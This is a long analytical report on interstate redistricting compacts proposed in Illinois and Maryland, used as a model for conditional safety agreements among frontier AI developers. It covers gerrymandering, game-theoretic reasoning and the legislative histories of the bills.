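# Interstate redistricting compacts as a model for safety agreements among AI developers

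## Why neither states nor AI developers want to show restraint alone

A redistricting compact is an agreement between US states to stop drawing electoral districts for one party's benefit. It binds each state only if others join. Legislators in Illinois and Maryland proposed such compacts in 2016 and 2017, and none has taken effect. The sponsors were responding to a problem that faces even a state that wants fair districts. If it draws them alone, it gives seats in Congress to the other party, while that party's states keep drawing lopsided districts.

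Companies that build the most capable AI models are in a similar position. A company that takes time to test carefully may lose customers and investors to a rival that releases sooner. The comparison is original to this report; the compacts' sponsors did not propose it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on cooperation among people and AI systems, contains the nearest published parallel. It uses an interstate compact on presidential elections to illustrate how conditional promises work.

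### How a map wins seats

After each ten-year census, the 435 seats in the US House of Representatives are divided among the states in proportion to population. Every state with more than one seat draws that many districts, each of which elects one member. The Constitution's Elections Clause leaves the rules for these elections to state legislatures but allows Congress to "make or alter" them. *Mutually Assured Democracy* (LeRoy, 2024), a law review comment in favour of redistricting compacts, explains that in most states a district map is an ordinary law, which the legislature passes and the governor signs. Where one party holds both the legislature and the governorship, that party draws the map. Some states instead use a redistricting commission, a body outside the legislature that draws or proposes maps. After the 2020 census, commissions enacted the maps of nine states, which hold about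 a quarter of House seats.

Gerrymandering means drawing districts to favour one party. The word dates from 1812, when a newspaper likened a district approved by Governor Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts to a salamander. Mapmakers have two main techniques, packing and cracking. Packing concentrates the other party's voters in a few districts, which that party wins with far more votes than it needs. Cracking spreads the rest across many districts, so that they fall short of a majority in each.

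Take an invented state with 500 voters and five districts of 100. Party A has 240 supporters and Party B has 260. The same voters can produce opposite results:

| Who draws the map | District 1 | Districts 2 to 5, each | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 16 A, 84 B | 56 A, 44 B | A 4, B 1 |
| Party B | 80 A, 20 B | 40 A, 60 B | A 1, B 4 |

Party A wins four seats out of five with 48 per cent of the vote. Nobody has changed sides or stayed at home.

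In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two congressional maps drawn for partisan advantage. In North Carolina, Republican legislators had told their mapmaker to produce ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones. One of the two Republicans in charge said he aimed for ten because he did not believe an 11–2 map was possible. Republicans won ten seats in 2016. In Maryland, Democrats had set out to take the Sixth District from the Republicans. Equalising the district's population required moving only about 10,000 people out, but the plan moved roughly 360,000 out and 350,000 in. A Democrat won the seat at the next election.

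The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal judges cannot decide whether a map is too partisan. The majority called the maps highly partisan and accepted that such gerrymandering is "incompatible with democratic principles". But some partisan motive in mapmaking is lawful, and the majority found no standard in the Constitution for deciding how much is too much. Justice Kagan, in dissent, proposed measuring how far the enacted map lies from the median partisan result among the maps that a state's own criteria would permit. The majority replied that those criteria vary by state and by year, and that no legal rule establishes whether 20 per cent from the median is acceptable and 60 per cent is not. The ruling did not affect the separate federal claims about unequal population and racial gerrymandering.

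That left Congress and the states. Congress could restrict partisan maps by statute, and members have introduced bills to do so, including one introduced in every Congress since 2005, but none has become law. States can create commissions, amend their constitutions or rely on their own courts, but these remedies have proved fragile. North Carolina's supreme court struck down a partisan map in 2022, then reversed itself a year later, after an election had changed its majority.

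### Why a state does not go first

A state legislature can therefore stop gerrymandering but has a strong reason not to, because House seats count towards a national majority. If Illinois, where Democrats draw the map, adopted neutral districts, Republicans would gain seats there, and Republicans in Florida would not have to do the same. This is usually called unilateral disarmament, which means giving up a competitive advantage while rivals keep theirs.

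Voters face the same calculation as politicians. LeRoy cites survey evidence that more voters care strongly about a congressional candidate's position on national issues than on local ones, so an extra seat for the opposing party is a real loss even to voters who dislike their own state's map. Rutt's 2026 newsletter essay, *Moloch Comes to Virginia*, explains why he voted for a partisan map that he thought indefensible on its merits. He argued that another state had already acted, so the remaining choice was between gerrymandering and "letting the other side gerrymander alone".

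An interstate compact could change that choice. It is a formal agreement that each member state enacts as law. About 200 were in effect in 2019, most of them on routine matters such as rivers, ports and professional licences. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to some compacts, though the Supreme Court has long read that requirement narrowly. LeRoy argues that compacts can also serve as commitment devices, meaning arrangements that make a promise hard to abandon. Under such a compact, a seat that moves to Republicans in one state would come with a matching seat for Democrats in another.

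### What competition does to caution in AI

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, put their number at roughly five; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. For such a company, restraint means testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and holding the model back until the safeguards work. The company alone bears the losses from the delay, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower risk.

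*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the feared result as a race to the bottom on safety. It uses a definition from Amanda Askell and colleagues, in which all the developers would do better if they could cooperate, yet each believes that it gains by defecting. OpenAI warns in its charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

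It is harder to establish how far competition has already eroded caution. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which applies a theory of how organisations come to accept growing risks as normal, cites safety researchers who left several developers and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. They saw the decisions up close, but people who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative study of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, finds pressure for rapid deployment at all four but less visible conflict over governance at Microsoft, which suggests that such pressure does not always lead to a public dispute.

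Experts disagree about how AI companies will respond to competitive pressure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, includes "competitive dynamics" among its risks. One participant expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when the firms know internally that serious harm is likely. Another thought the industry could easily slow the race, because developers want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the public backlash that would follow.

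*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides the most direct test. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The maximum setback risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

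The researchers had preregistered the prediction that a higher risk would make people play more safely, yet players chose Unsafe about as often at 60 per cent risk as at 90. A separate measure of each player's attitude to risk did not predict their choices either, but the opponent's moves did. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were a little under twice as high after the opponent had done so, based on coefficients of about 0.6 in the fullest regressions. Players also seemed more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions.

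These findings come from an unplanned analysis, so they need to be replicated, and people playing a short game may behave differently from companies with boards and lawyers. In the game, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a dangerous AI release could also hurt people with no stake in the race. Developers therefore probably have less incentive to be careful than the players did.

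Competition does not always make AI less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can encourage developers to make AI safer. The effect of competition also depends on how close the rivals are. In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a formal model by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners to win.

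### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model for situations like these. Two sides each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to show restraint or cheat. Here, cheating means gerrymandering, or cutting safety work to release sooner. "Cheat" is the customary word even when nobody has promised anything. The numbers below show what one side receives, and higher is better.

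| | The other side restrains | The other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 1 |
| **Cheat** | 5 | 2 |

If the other side shows restraint, cheating yields 5 and restraint yields 3. If the other side cheats, cheating yields 2 and restraint yields 1. Cheating is better in both cases, so a side can choose it without guessing what the other will do. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. The other side faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both cheat and get 2, although both could have had 3 by showing restraint.

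This can happen even if neither side is malicious or thinks badly of the other. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise without enforcement does not change the payoffs in the table.

The model depends on the ranking of the payoffs, and part of that ranking is doubtful for redistricting. If both parties gerrymander, their gains may roughly cancel out across the country. This happened after the 2020 census, when the new maps produced national parity between the parties, as Krislov (2024) finds in *Reflecting on the 2020 Redistricting Cycle*. If both parties then stopped, the national balance might hardly move. In that case, a party that cares only about its total number of seats would be indifferent between mutual gerrymandering and mutual restraint, and the 3 and the 2 in the table should be equal.

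The extra point for mutual restraint must represent a benefit other than seats. For LeRoy, that benefit is competitive elections, which many voters value for their own sake. Krislov adds that an agreement could create electoral opportunities for state legislators. Both benefits are plausible, but voters seem more likely to gain than politicians in safe districts, and in most states politicians would have to pass the compact.

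For AI developers, the extra point represents a lower chance of a disaster that would damage all of them, so a developer that considers such a disaster very unlikely will see little difference between 3 and 2. The payoff of 5 for cheating alone is also disputed. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, maintain that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Restraint is not the rational choice in the table above, so their conclusion requires other payoffs or a different game. For example, an unsafe system might endanger its own builder so badly that cheating alone is worth 2.5 instead of 5. Restraint would then be the best reply to restraint, and each side would need only assurance that the other will hold back too. The opposite view, quoted in the blog post *The AI Race is Not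 a Prisoner's Dilemma*, is that the prize for pulling ahead is so large that no agreement could survive it.

### A promise that binds only if the other side makes it

Suppose each side, before it chooses, enacts the rule "I will show restraint if and only if you have enacted this rule too." This is a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if named others make the same promise.

If both sides enact the rule, both conditions are met, both sides restrain, and each receives 3. If only one side enacts it, the condition fails and the rule lies dormant. Both sides then cheat, as they would have done anyway, and each receives 2. If neither enacts it, each again receives 2. The choice is no longer between restraining and cheating but between enacting and refusing:

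| | The other side enacts | The other side refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Enact** | 3 | 2 |
| **Refuse** | 2 | 2 |

Enacting is never worse than refusing, and it is better when the other side also enacts. The payoffs of 1 and 5 no longer appear in the table, because neither side can end up restraining itself alone or taking advantage of a rival that does. The result therefore holds however tempting it is to cheat, as long as mutual restraint is better than mutual cheating and restraining alone is worse than both.

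If one side promises restraint unconditionally, the other will cheat, because cheating gets it 5 instead of 3, and the side that promised is left with 1. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* likewise argues that an unconditional commitment is not enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma but a conditional one is, though the conditional kind is usually harder to construct. Its example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which states promise their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote. Each state passes its own law, but none of the laws takes effect until the member states together hold a majority of the electors, so the separate conditional promises work as one joint promise.

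Suppose each side promises to show restraint if the other does. Both promises are kept if both sides show restraint, but also if neither does, so two cautious sides could wait for each other indefinitely. Making each promise depend on the other side's enactment of the agreement avoids this problem, because enactment is a public act that each side can confirm before it gives anything up.

Even so, a side that is sure the other will refuse gets 2 whether or not it enacts, so "never worse" gives it no reason to act. Enacting also has drawbacks in practice, such as a fight in the legislature or anger from investors. Let *c* be the size of those drawbacks, on the same scale as the payoffs, and let *p* be the probability that the other side enacts. Refusing brings 2. Enacting brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − *c*, or 2 + *p* − *c*, so it is better only when *p* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.2, a side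 must believe there is more than a one-in-five chance that its rival will enact. Mutual refusal can therefore persist for years even if both sides calculate correctly.

The argument also assumes that both sides keep their promises. Once both have enacted the rule, the first table applies again, and a side that breaks its promise while the other keeps its own gets 5 instead of 3. A legislature can repeal a law and a company can rewrite a policy, so something outside the rule has to hold them to it. In a contest with many rounds, fear of retaliation may help keep them to it.

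A state or developer can retaliate against a breach only if it can detect one. States can check each other's district maps because they are public, but a company may shorten a safety test without leaving any sign visible to outsiders.

Finally, the table covers only two sides. A third developer could free ride by staying outside the agreement and taking the customers that the other two give up by waiting. This might reduce the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 1.5. Refusing to enact the rule would still bring 2, so enacting it would be a mistake.

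## Illinois's 2016 compact, which required 38 states to join

An agreement can reduce free riding by leaving almost nobody outside it. Senate Bill 322, sponsored by the Chicago Democrat Kwame Raoul and passed by the Illinois Senate on 12 May 2016, proposed an Interstate Compact for Fair Representation that would take effect only when every state with three or more congressional districts had enacted it. There were 38 such states, so the compact would not bind Illinois until 37 others had joined.

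According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 322*, Senator John Cullerton filed the bill in January 2015 as a technical change to a law on salaries. Raoul took it over on 19 April 2016 and filed a first version of the compact the same day. That draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 322* (2016), covered only congressional maps. It gave each state a 20-member commission, with each party's state chair choosing half the members, and let the legislature accept or reject the commission's map. In early May Raoul replaced the draft with a version that also covered state legislative districts and removed the legislature's vote. The clauses on joining, leaving and release hardly changed.

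### A commission in every state

The final text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Interstate Compact for Fair Representation Act* (2016). It fits a type that LeRoy calls reciprocal single-state commissions, in which each member state sets up its own commission on a common pattern, with no joint body above them. Each commission has 14 members, who serve for ten years. Five belong to the state's largest party, five to the second largest and four to neither.

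Raoul took much of the selection process from California. The state auditor invites applications and screens out anyone who holds or seeks elected office, or has done so in the past ten years. The auditor also screens out the spouses, parents and children of current officeholders and candidates, party and campaign staff, and registered lobbyists.

An applicant belongs to a party if they voted in its primary in three of the last four statewide primary elections. An unaffiliated applicant must have voted in no more than one of the four, or have voted for a smaller party in at least two. Someone who had voted in exactly two Democratic primaries and no others would fit neither definition and could not serve.

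The selection then runs through the first half of the year after each census:

| Step | Largest party | Second party | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor shortlists applicants, by 1 May | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Legislative leaders strike names, by 15 May | up to 8 | up to 8 | up to 8 |
| Auditor draws members by lot, by 1 June | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Those eight choose six more, by 1 July | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Full commission** | **5** | **5** | **4** |

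The leaders of the two largest parties in each chamber, four people in all, may each strike two names from each group, which leaves at least 12 per group for the draw. A leader can therefore keep out a few disliked applicants but cannot choose who is drawn. The first eight members can then correct an unrepresentative draw, since the commission must reflect the state's race and gender demographics.

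A map needs nine votes, including at least three from each party's members and three from the unaffiliated members. Three members of either party can block a map, and so can two unaffiliated members.

The commission must follow a ranked list of criteria. Equal population comes first, then the Voting Rights Act (the main federal law protecting minority voters) and the ability of minority voters to elect or influence a candidate. City and county boundaries rank lower. The commission must ignore where incumbents live and may not draw a district to favour a party. It should create competitive districts only where this would not significantly harm the other goals. Competitiveness therefore ranks low, although LeRoy thinks it is the benefit that would persuade voters to accept a compact.

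An approved map becomes law without a vote in the legislature. If the commission has not delivered one by 15 September, the state's highest court appoints special masters to draw the map under the same criteria and certifies the result by 1 October.

The commission may not adopt another map before the next census. This ban mentions only the commission, but a legislature that substituted its own map mid-decade would breach the compact by failing to implement the commission's map. Raoul cited a precedent to the Senate, saying that Texas had redrawn its districts mid-decade because it saw a chance to gain seats.

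### Every state has a veto

The 12 states below the threshold had one or two districts each, so they held at most 24 of the 435 House seats. A state with one district has no lines to draw, and a state with two has few ways to draw them. The threshold therefore left almost no room for free riders. The drafters also didn't need to find states whose losses would offset each other, because both parties would give up their gerrymanders everywhere at once.

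Any one of the 38 states could stop the compact by doing nothing. If each of the other 37 independently had a 90 per cent chance of enacting it, the chance that all of them would is 0.9 to the power of 37, or about 2 per cent. For a one-in-five chance overall, each state would have to be about 96 per cent likely to join. States watch each other, so these figures are too pessimistic if early enactments encourage others to join. However, 90 per cent is a generous guess for a legislature whose majority depends on the maps it draws.

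A second clause extended the veto to states that were not on the original list. If a non-member grew enough to be entitled to a third district after a later census, the compact would be suspended until that state enacted it. States learn their new seat totals shortly before mapmaking starts, so that state would have only months to pass the law while 38 states waited. Small states could avoid the problem by joining early, since the compact was open to any state, but they were not required to. The compact would remain in force if a member shrank from three districts to two.

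### Leaving, and being released

Any member could withdraw. The only limit was that a withdrawal in the six months before a general election for Congress or the state legislature did not take effect until officials had certified the results. This would stop a state from leaving in August and using a new map in November's election.

The compact would not protect the mapmaking stage, when a state has most to gain by leaving. Commissions draw maps in the year after the census, and the next congressional election comes in November of the following year. In most states, a legislature that disliked the commission's draft could therefore withdraw during the mapmaking year with immediate effect.

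A release clause protected the other members. It freed them from their duties if any member's commission failed to adopt a plan, or if any member's attorney general found that another member had "repealed, replaced, or failed to implement any aspect of this compact". Release was optional, so states could still keep their commissions.

The first trigger, deadlock, fits badly with the rest of the text. When a commission deadlocks, a court draws a neutral map, so the state's majority party gains nothing. Yet the deadlock still frees the other 37 states to gerrymander, and three commissioners from one party are enough to cause it. Deadlock was a realistic prospect. According to the majority in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Hooker v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2016), Illinois had turned to a backup commission after four of the five censuses since 1970, and that commission had deadlocked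 three times. The compact's design should have done better, because the backup commission had eight members split evenly between the parties and no unaffiliated members to mediate. But that design would have had to succeed in 38 states at once. If each commission independently had a 98 per cent chance of agreeing on a map, the chance that all 38 would agree would be about 46 per cent.

The attorney general's finding, by contrast, is too easy to make. The text sets no standard of evidence and gives the accused state no hearing or time to correct the problem. "Any aspect" could include announcing a public hearing six days ahead instead of seven. An attorney general could also use the power to help their own state leave. Five months before an election, that state could not withdraw with immediate effect, but its attorney general could release it at once by finding a fault in one of the 37 other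 states.

A clause this sensitive discourages cheating, since a cheater would soon face retaliation from everyone. It also makes the agreement fragile, because an honest failure or a pretext has the same effect as a real breach.

### The floor debate

Raoul opened by citing President Obama's speech to the Illinois legislature that February, which called for an end to partisan mapmaking in every state, not only those where Democrats were in charge. Raoul recalled that one side of the chamber applauded loudly for reform but not at all for making it national. He warned against unilateral disarmament by one party's states. He said legislators in Republican-controlled Georgia were willing to discuss the idea, and he planned to promote it that summer at a national conference of state legislators in Chicago.

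According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Transcript* (2016), Dale Righter, a Republican, first asked Raoul whether the compact would let other states influence how Illinois drew its districts. Raoul replied that the other states would be following a pattern set by Illinois. Righter then asked how Raoul would bring in unwilling states. Raoul pointed to talks between legislators and to the National Popular Vote compact, under which a growing list of states puts pressure on the rest.

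The comparison with the popular-vote compact has a weakness, because that compact needs only enough states to make up a majority of presidential electors and can take effect while many states refuse. Each new member brings it visibly closer to that threshold, and no single state can hold it up. Under Raoul's bill, even 37 states that had enacted the compact would not have been bound by it until a 38th joined.

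Righter's most damaging question was whether Illinois would first have to amend its constitution, which gives the legislature the job of drawing state legislative districts. Raoul said an amendment would follow once all the other states had embraced the compact. Righter asked whether it was wise to make a promise before securing the amendment needed to keep it. Raoul expected national agreement to create enough pressure to pass the amendment.

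This answer undermines the conditional commitment. The 37 other states could have enacted the compact and found that Illinois, which wrote it, still lacked the legal power to carry out part of it. If the amendment then failed, Illinois would be in breach from the first day and the other states would be free to leave.

Jim Oberweis, another Republican, supported redistricting reform but opposed the bill over one provision. Illinois places two state House districts inside each state Senate district, and a late amendment called for states to consider relaxing such rules where that would help minority voters. Oberweis objected because he wanted mapmakers to have as little freedom as possible. The bill's Republican co-sponsor, Sam McCann, called it a "conversation starter", and Raoul agreed when he closed the debate. The bill passed by 42 votes to 6, with 9 senators voting "present", which counts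 neither for nor against.

### Whether the vote cost anything

A senator who wanted to keep gerrymandering could have voted for this bill at little risk. If such a senator put the chance of 37 other enactments at 2 per cent, voting yes would still be the better choice unless losing control of the maps would hurt more than 50 times as much as the credit for supporting reform would help. The missing constitutional amendment reduced the risk further. The 42 votes are therefore weak evidence that senators were willing to give anything up.

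Republicans would also probably have lost more seats than Democrats if every state had adopted neutral maps. LeRoy notes that in 2012, the first election held under the maps then in force, Republicans won a 33-seat House majority with fewer votes nationally than Democrats, helped by a national redistricting strategy. Illinois Democrats therefore had a partisan reason to favor the compact, and Republican legislatures elsewhere had a reason to ignore it.

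The other redistricting proposals of that spring add to the suspicion. On the day Raoul took over the bill, Rich Miller, who runs the Illinois political newsletter Capitol Fax, described an old tactic in *Here comes the criss-cross?* (Miller, 2016). The House passes one reform and the Senate passes another, so members of both chambers can say they voted for change, but nothing becomes law. Miller was writing about a state constitutional amendment that Raoul also sponsored, and what he described then happened. The Senate passed Raoul's amendment, but the House never gave it a hearing. The House passed a rival amendment 105 to 7, as Lincoln Daily News reported, but it failed in a Senate subcommittee.

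Raoul's compact could not take effect until 37 other states joined. His amendment needed no other state's consent, but it was a much weaker reform. The legislature would still draw the maps, and outsiders would step in only if legislators failed to agree. The campaign group Common Cause, quoted in *Common Cause turns thumbs down on Raoul proposal* (Miller, 2016), thought that would almost never happen.

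Fear of unilateral disarmament explains this pattern well enough for congressional maps. It cannot explain why the compact also covered state legislative districts, which Raoul's first draft had left out. Neutral districts for the Illinois legislature would not give Republicans any seats in Congress, so Illinois did not need to wait for Texas before adopting them. LeRoy limits his own proposal to congressional seats partly because state seats cannot be traded in this way, since a Democrat in Florida's legislature does not help a Democratic voter in Illinois.

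A citizens' initiative called Independent Maps offered that local reform by proposing to have an 11-member commission draw state legislative districts. Almost 564,000 people signed petitions to put it on the November ballot. Opponents sued within five days of its filing. According to WCBU's *Senate OKs interstate redistricting plan*, their attorney had served as general counsel to Michael Madigan, the Democratic House Speaker, although Madigan's spokesman said the Speaker was not involved. In August the Illinois Supreme Court blocked the measure 4–3 in *Hooker*. Illinois Issues' *What’s Up With The Judicial ‘Smackdown’ Of Remap Referendums?* reports that the court split along party lines, with the Democratic justices holding that the proposal exceeded what voters may initiate because it gave the state auditor general a new role. Raoul's compact also relied on a state auditor. The limit applies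 only to citizens' initiatives, so the legislature could have proposed such a commission itself.

The ruling came three months after the Senate vote, so it can't show what senators intended in May. Raoul also objected that the initiative did too little to protect minority voters, a concern unrelated to party advantage. In a statement carried by Capitol Fax's *MALDEF prefers Franks remap reform over Independent Maps’ proposal* (2016), the Latino civil rights group MALDEF similarly feared that the initiative's firm rule on respecting local boundaries would conflict with minority voting rights. The compact ranks those rights well above local boundaries, which is consistent with Raoul's stated reason. He had also recruited Republican co-sponsors in both chambers and been open that the bill was meant to start a discussion. He may well have been sincere, even if many of the senators who voted with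 him risked nothing. A year later, two critics in the Baltimore Sun (2017) made the same charge against Maryland's compact, dismissing it as a "frivolous distraction".

In the House, Democrat Kelly Cassidy and Republican Mark Batinick took up the bill. The House sent it to the Rules Committee on 16 May, and it was still there when the session ended on 10 January 2017.

A compact among fewer states would have been a harder test of sincerity, because it might have taken effect, and senators who voted yes would have had to consider the consequences seriously. LeRoy suggests grouping Illinois with Indiana and Wisconsin, so that only two other states would have to join instead of 37. Each has about half as many seats as Illinois and leans more conservative, so together they might balance what Illinois Democrats gave up. Krislov, who consulted Batinick among other politicians, also proposes agreements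 among states whose gerrymanders offset each other.

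## Maryland's compacts with one state and with five

Maryland legislators had already proposed compacts among fewer states. Democrats controlled mapmaking there, as in Illinois, and their 2011 map gave them seven of the state's eight House seats. Republicans in neighbouring Virginia drew a map the same year and won eight of eleven. In 2016 Jamie Raskin, a Democratic state senator now in Congress, proposed that the two states give up their gerrymanders together. In 2017 the legislature passed a different bill, under which Maryland would reform its redistricting only if five other states did, and Governor Larry Hogan, a Republican, vetoed it.

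### The Potomac Compact

Raskin introduced Senate Bill 762, the Potomac Compact for Fair Representation, on 5 February 2016, according to FairVote's *Fair Representation Interstate Compacts*. FairVote, which campaigns for proportional voting, testified in its favour. The bill failed, and by 2020 legislators had introduced six more under the same title. Sources differ on the bill numbers because the title covers two different compacts:

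| Year | Bill | House sponsor or senator | Who would draw the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SB 762 | Raskin | One commission for both states |
| 2017 | HB 622 | Al Carr | One commission for both states |
| 2018 | HB 477 | Al Carr | One commission for both states |
| 2018 | HB 537 | Kirill Reznik | Each state's own nonpartisan staff |
| 2019 | HB 67 | Kirill Reznik | Each state's own nonpartisan staff |
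| 2020 | HB 182, with SB 204 in the Senate | Kirill Reznik | Each state's own nonpartisan staff |

LeRoy counts Reznik's three House bills as reintroductions of Raskin's and leaves out HB 477. The Maryland General Assembly (2018) lists both of that year's bills, each with an unfavourable committee report.

Carr's first version, the Maryland General Assembly's *Potomac Compact for Fair Representation* (2017), gave each state six seats on the joint commission, two each for its majority party, its minority party and people in neither. A nonpartisan agency in each state would draw that state's six members by lot from a pool of 30. The twelve members would then choose a thirteenth from outside both states, such as an academic known for independent judgement.

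A map needed seven votes, including at least one from each of the three groups in the state being mapped. Three Marylanders and four outsiders could therefore adopt a map for Maryland over the objections of the other three Marylanders. LeRoy sees an advantage in mixing members from different states, because a party that captured one state's members would still face the other state's. But outside influence makes legislators nervous. LeRoy's example is the Electronic Registration Information Center, through which states share voter-roll data. Nine states have left it since 2022, citing worries about data security.

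Each legislature kept final approval of its own state's map. It had to vote on the commission's plan at least 30 days before the state needed a map in place, and it could reject the plan but not amend it. Without the ban on amendments, a legislature could have moved a few boundaries and restored its gerrymander.

The clause provides only that no state has to implement its map until at least one other member has adopted its own. This is weaker than the duty to follow that LeRoy describes, under which one state's adoption of its map obliges the other to adopt too. The clause makes it fairly safe to go first, since Maryland could approve its map and then drop it if Virginia refused, but it does not require Virginia to approve anything. If both legislatures voted no, the bill named nobody else to draw neutral maps.

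The release clause had the same two triggers as the one in Illinois's bill, but such a clause is less likely to be triggered in a compact with only two members. If each map had a 98 per cent chance of adoption, both would be adopted about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for all 38 maps in the Illinois plan.

Raskin also wanted the commission to be able to replace single-member districts with larger ones that each elect several representatives. Maryland could have two four-seat districts, and Virginia could have two three-seat districts and one five-seat district. Voters would rank the candidates or use another proportional method. The bill guaranteed a seat to any candidate with more than *V*/(*n* + 1) votes, where *V* is the number of votes cast and *n* the number of seats. In a four-seat district, that threshold is a fifth of the vote, which no more than four candidates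 can exceed.

Boundaries matter much less under such a system. If 35 per cent of voters in a four-seat district rank one party's candidates first, that party wins at least one of the four seats wherever the boundary runs. The commission also had to aim for a delegation that broadly reflected the state's political preferences. This goal ranked third, after equal population and compliance with the Voting Rights Act and other laws.

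The multi-member districts probably did the compact more harm than good. A 1967 federal law requires single-member districts, so the 2017 bill, which was meant to get round Congress's inaction, could not take effect until Congress approved the change. LeRoy reports that Krislov names scepticism about multi-member districts as a key reason for the compact's failure.

Under the bill, if Virginia had not joined by 1 January 2019, any one of 11 other states could take its place. They ranged from Pennsylvania, with 18 House seats, to West Virginia, with three.

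### What legislators doubted

The Washington Times (2016) reported that members of a state Senate committee liked the idea of a compact at a hearing on 3 March 2016 but doubted it was feasible. Thomas V. Mike Miller, the Democratic president of the Senate, thought Congress should push all 50 states to redraw their district lines fairly. Republicans called the Democrats' proposals delaying tactics. Senator Stephen Waugh said Maryland was denying people their rights "because we're waiting for someone else to fix themselves".

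Waugh's objection is more fundamental than the charge of delay. If a state owes its own voters fair districts, Virginia's conduct does not excuse Maryland from drawing them. A conditional offer makes sense only if the main harm of gerrymandering is its effect on who controls the House, because control of the House depends on what other states do.

Reznik, then a delegate who had proposed his own compact, gave a more practical reason for pessimism. He said voters across the political spectrum disliked gerrymandering, but no one had yet lost an election over it.

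LeRoy cites one of the later hearings, in 2020, at which legislators asked how states could make promises to each other and keep them. One complained that the Susquehanna River Basin Compact, an agreement on a shared river, had failed to control pollution from upstream. LeRoy answers that the river compact depends on its commission to investigate and sue, whereas a state whose redistricting partner cheats can simply gerrymander again. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of cheating, but it does not address the problem of a partner that never joins.

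### Pinsky's and Reznik's versions

Senator Paul Pinsky had tried a simpler design, probably in early 2013. His bill set up a five-member commission for Maryland, but only if another state also adopted a nonpartisan process. The other state had to have between six and ten House seats and a legislature controlled by the opposite party. According to Lazarick's *‘Bilateral disarmament’ proposed to reform congressional redistricting*, Pinsky estimated that six to ten states would qualify. He had voted for the 2011 map and admitted that it was unfair. Two Republicans and three Democrats co-sponsored the bill. Pinsky proposed the idea again in 2016, when he called it "naive" for Maryland to give up its advantage alone.

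Reznik first suggested a compact of Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania in 2016, and The Washington Times reported that the other two states were considering similar bills. His 2018 version included only Maryland and Virginia. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Potomac Compact for Fair Representation* (2018), it dropped the joint commission and the multi-member districts. Nonpartisan legislative staff would draw Maryland's map, with help from specialists such as a demographer and a mathematician, and Virginia would have to adopt a similar process by 1 January 2020.

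Reznik also closed the gap in Raskin's design. If the legislature rejected the first map, the staff would draw a second. If it rejected that one too, the state's highest court would draw the map. Iowa uses a similar staff-led process. Its legislature may write its own map after rejecting three from the staff, but it had never done so since the process began in 1980.

Virginia was no longer a suitable partner by the time the House held a hearing on the 2020 version. Republicans had recently lost its legislature, as Maryland Matters' *Hogan, Other Redistricting Reformers Give it the Old College Try* noted, so the bill now paired two states under Democratic control. Democrats would have risked losing seats in Maryland with no Republican mapmakers to bargain with in Virginia. This change would have been less of a problem for Pinsky's bill, which set out criteria for a partner state instead of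 naming one.

### Why the losses have to match

*Recovering from Rucho* (2025), a law review essay, explains how one state's fair map can make the House as a whole less fair. Maryland and Virginia illustrate this. The first row below gives the results of their 2011 maps, and the other two assume that neutral maps would give Democrats five seats in each state:

| | Maryland | Virginia | Both states |
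|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 maps | D 7, R 1 | D 3, R 8 | D 10, R 9 |
| Only Maryland reforms | D 5, R 3 | D 3, R 8 | D 8, R 11 |
| Both reform | D 5, R 3 | D 5, R 6 | D 10, R 9 |

If only Maryland adopts a fairer map, Democrats lose two seats. If both states do, each party loses two seats in one state and gains two in the other, so neither loses seats in Congress overall.

The balance of a compact can shift before anyone signs it. Federal judges imposed a new map on Virginia shortly before Raskin introduced his bill. Plier and Richie acknowledged in *Groundbreaking Maryland Legislation Seeks to End Congressional Gerrymandering with Fair Representation* that the map gave Republicans an edge in seven districts. On the assumptions in the table, Virginia Republicans then had only one seat left to give up, while Maryland Democrats still had two.

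LeRoy's example of Illinois with Indiana and Wisconsin can be checked in the same way. Illinois has 17 seats, and the other two have nine and eight, which also makes 17. The table compares the delegations elected in 2024 with a division of seats in proportion to each state's two-party presidential vote that year:

| State | Seats | Elected in 2024 | In proportion to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 17 | D 14, R 3 | D 9, R 8 |
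| Indiana | 9 | D 2, R 7 | D 4, R 5 |
| Wisconsin | 8 | D 2, R 6 | D 4, R 4 |
| **Total** | **34** | **D 18, R 16** | **D 17, R 17** |

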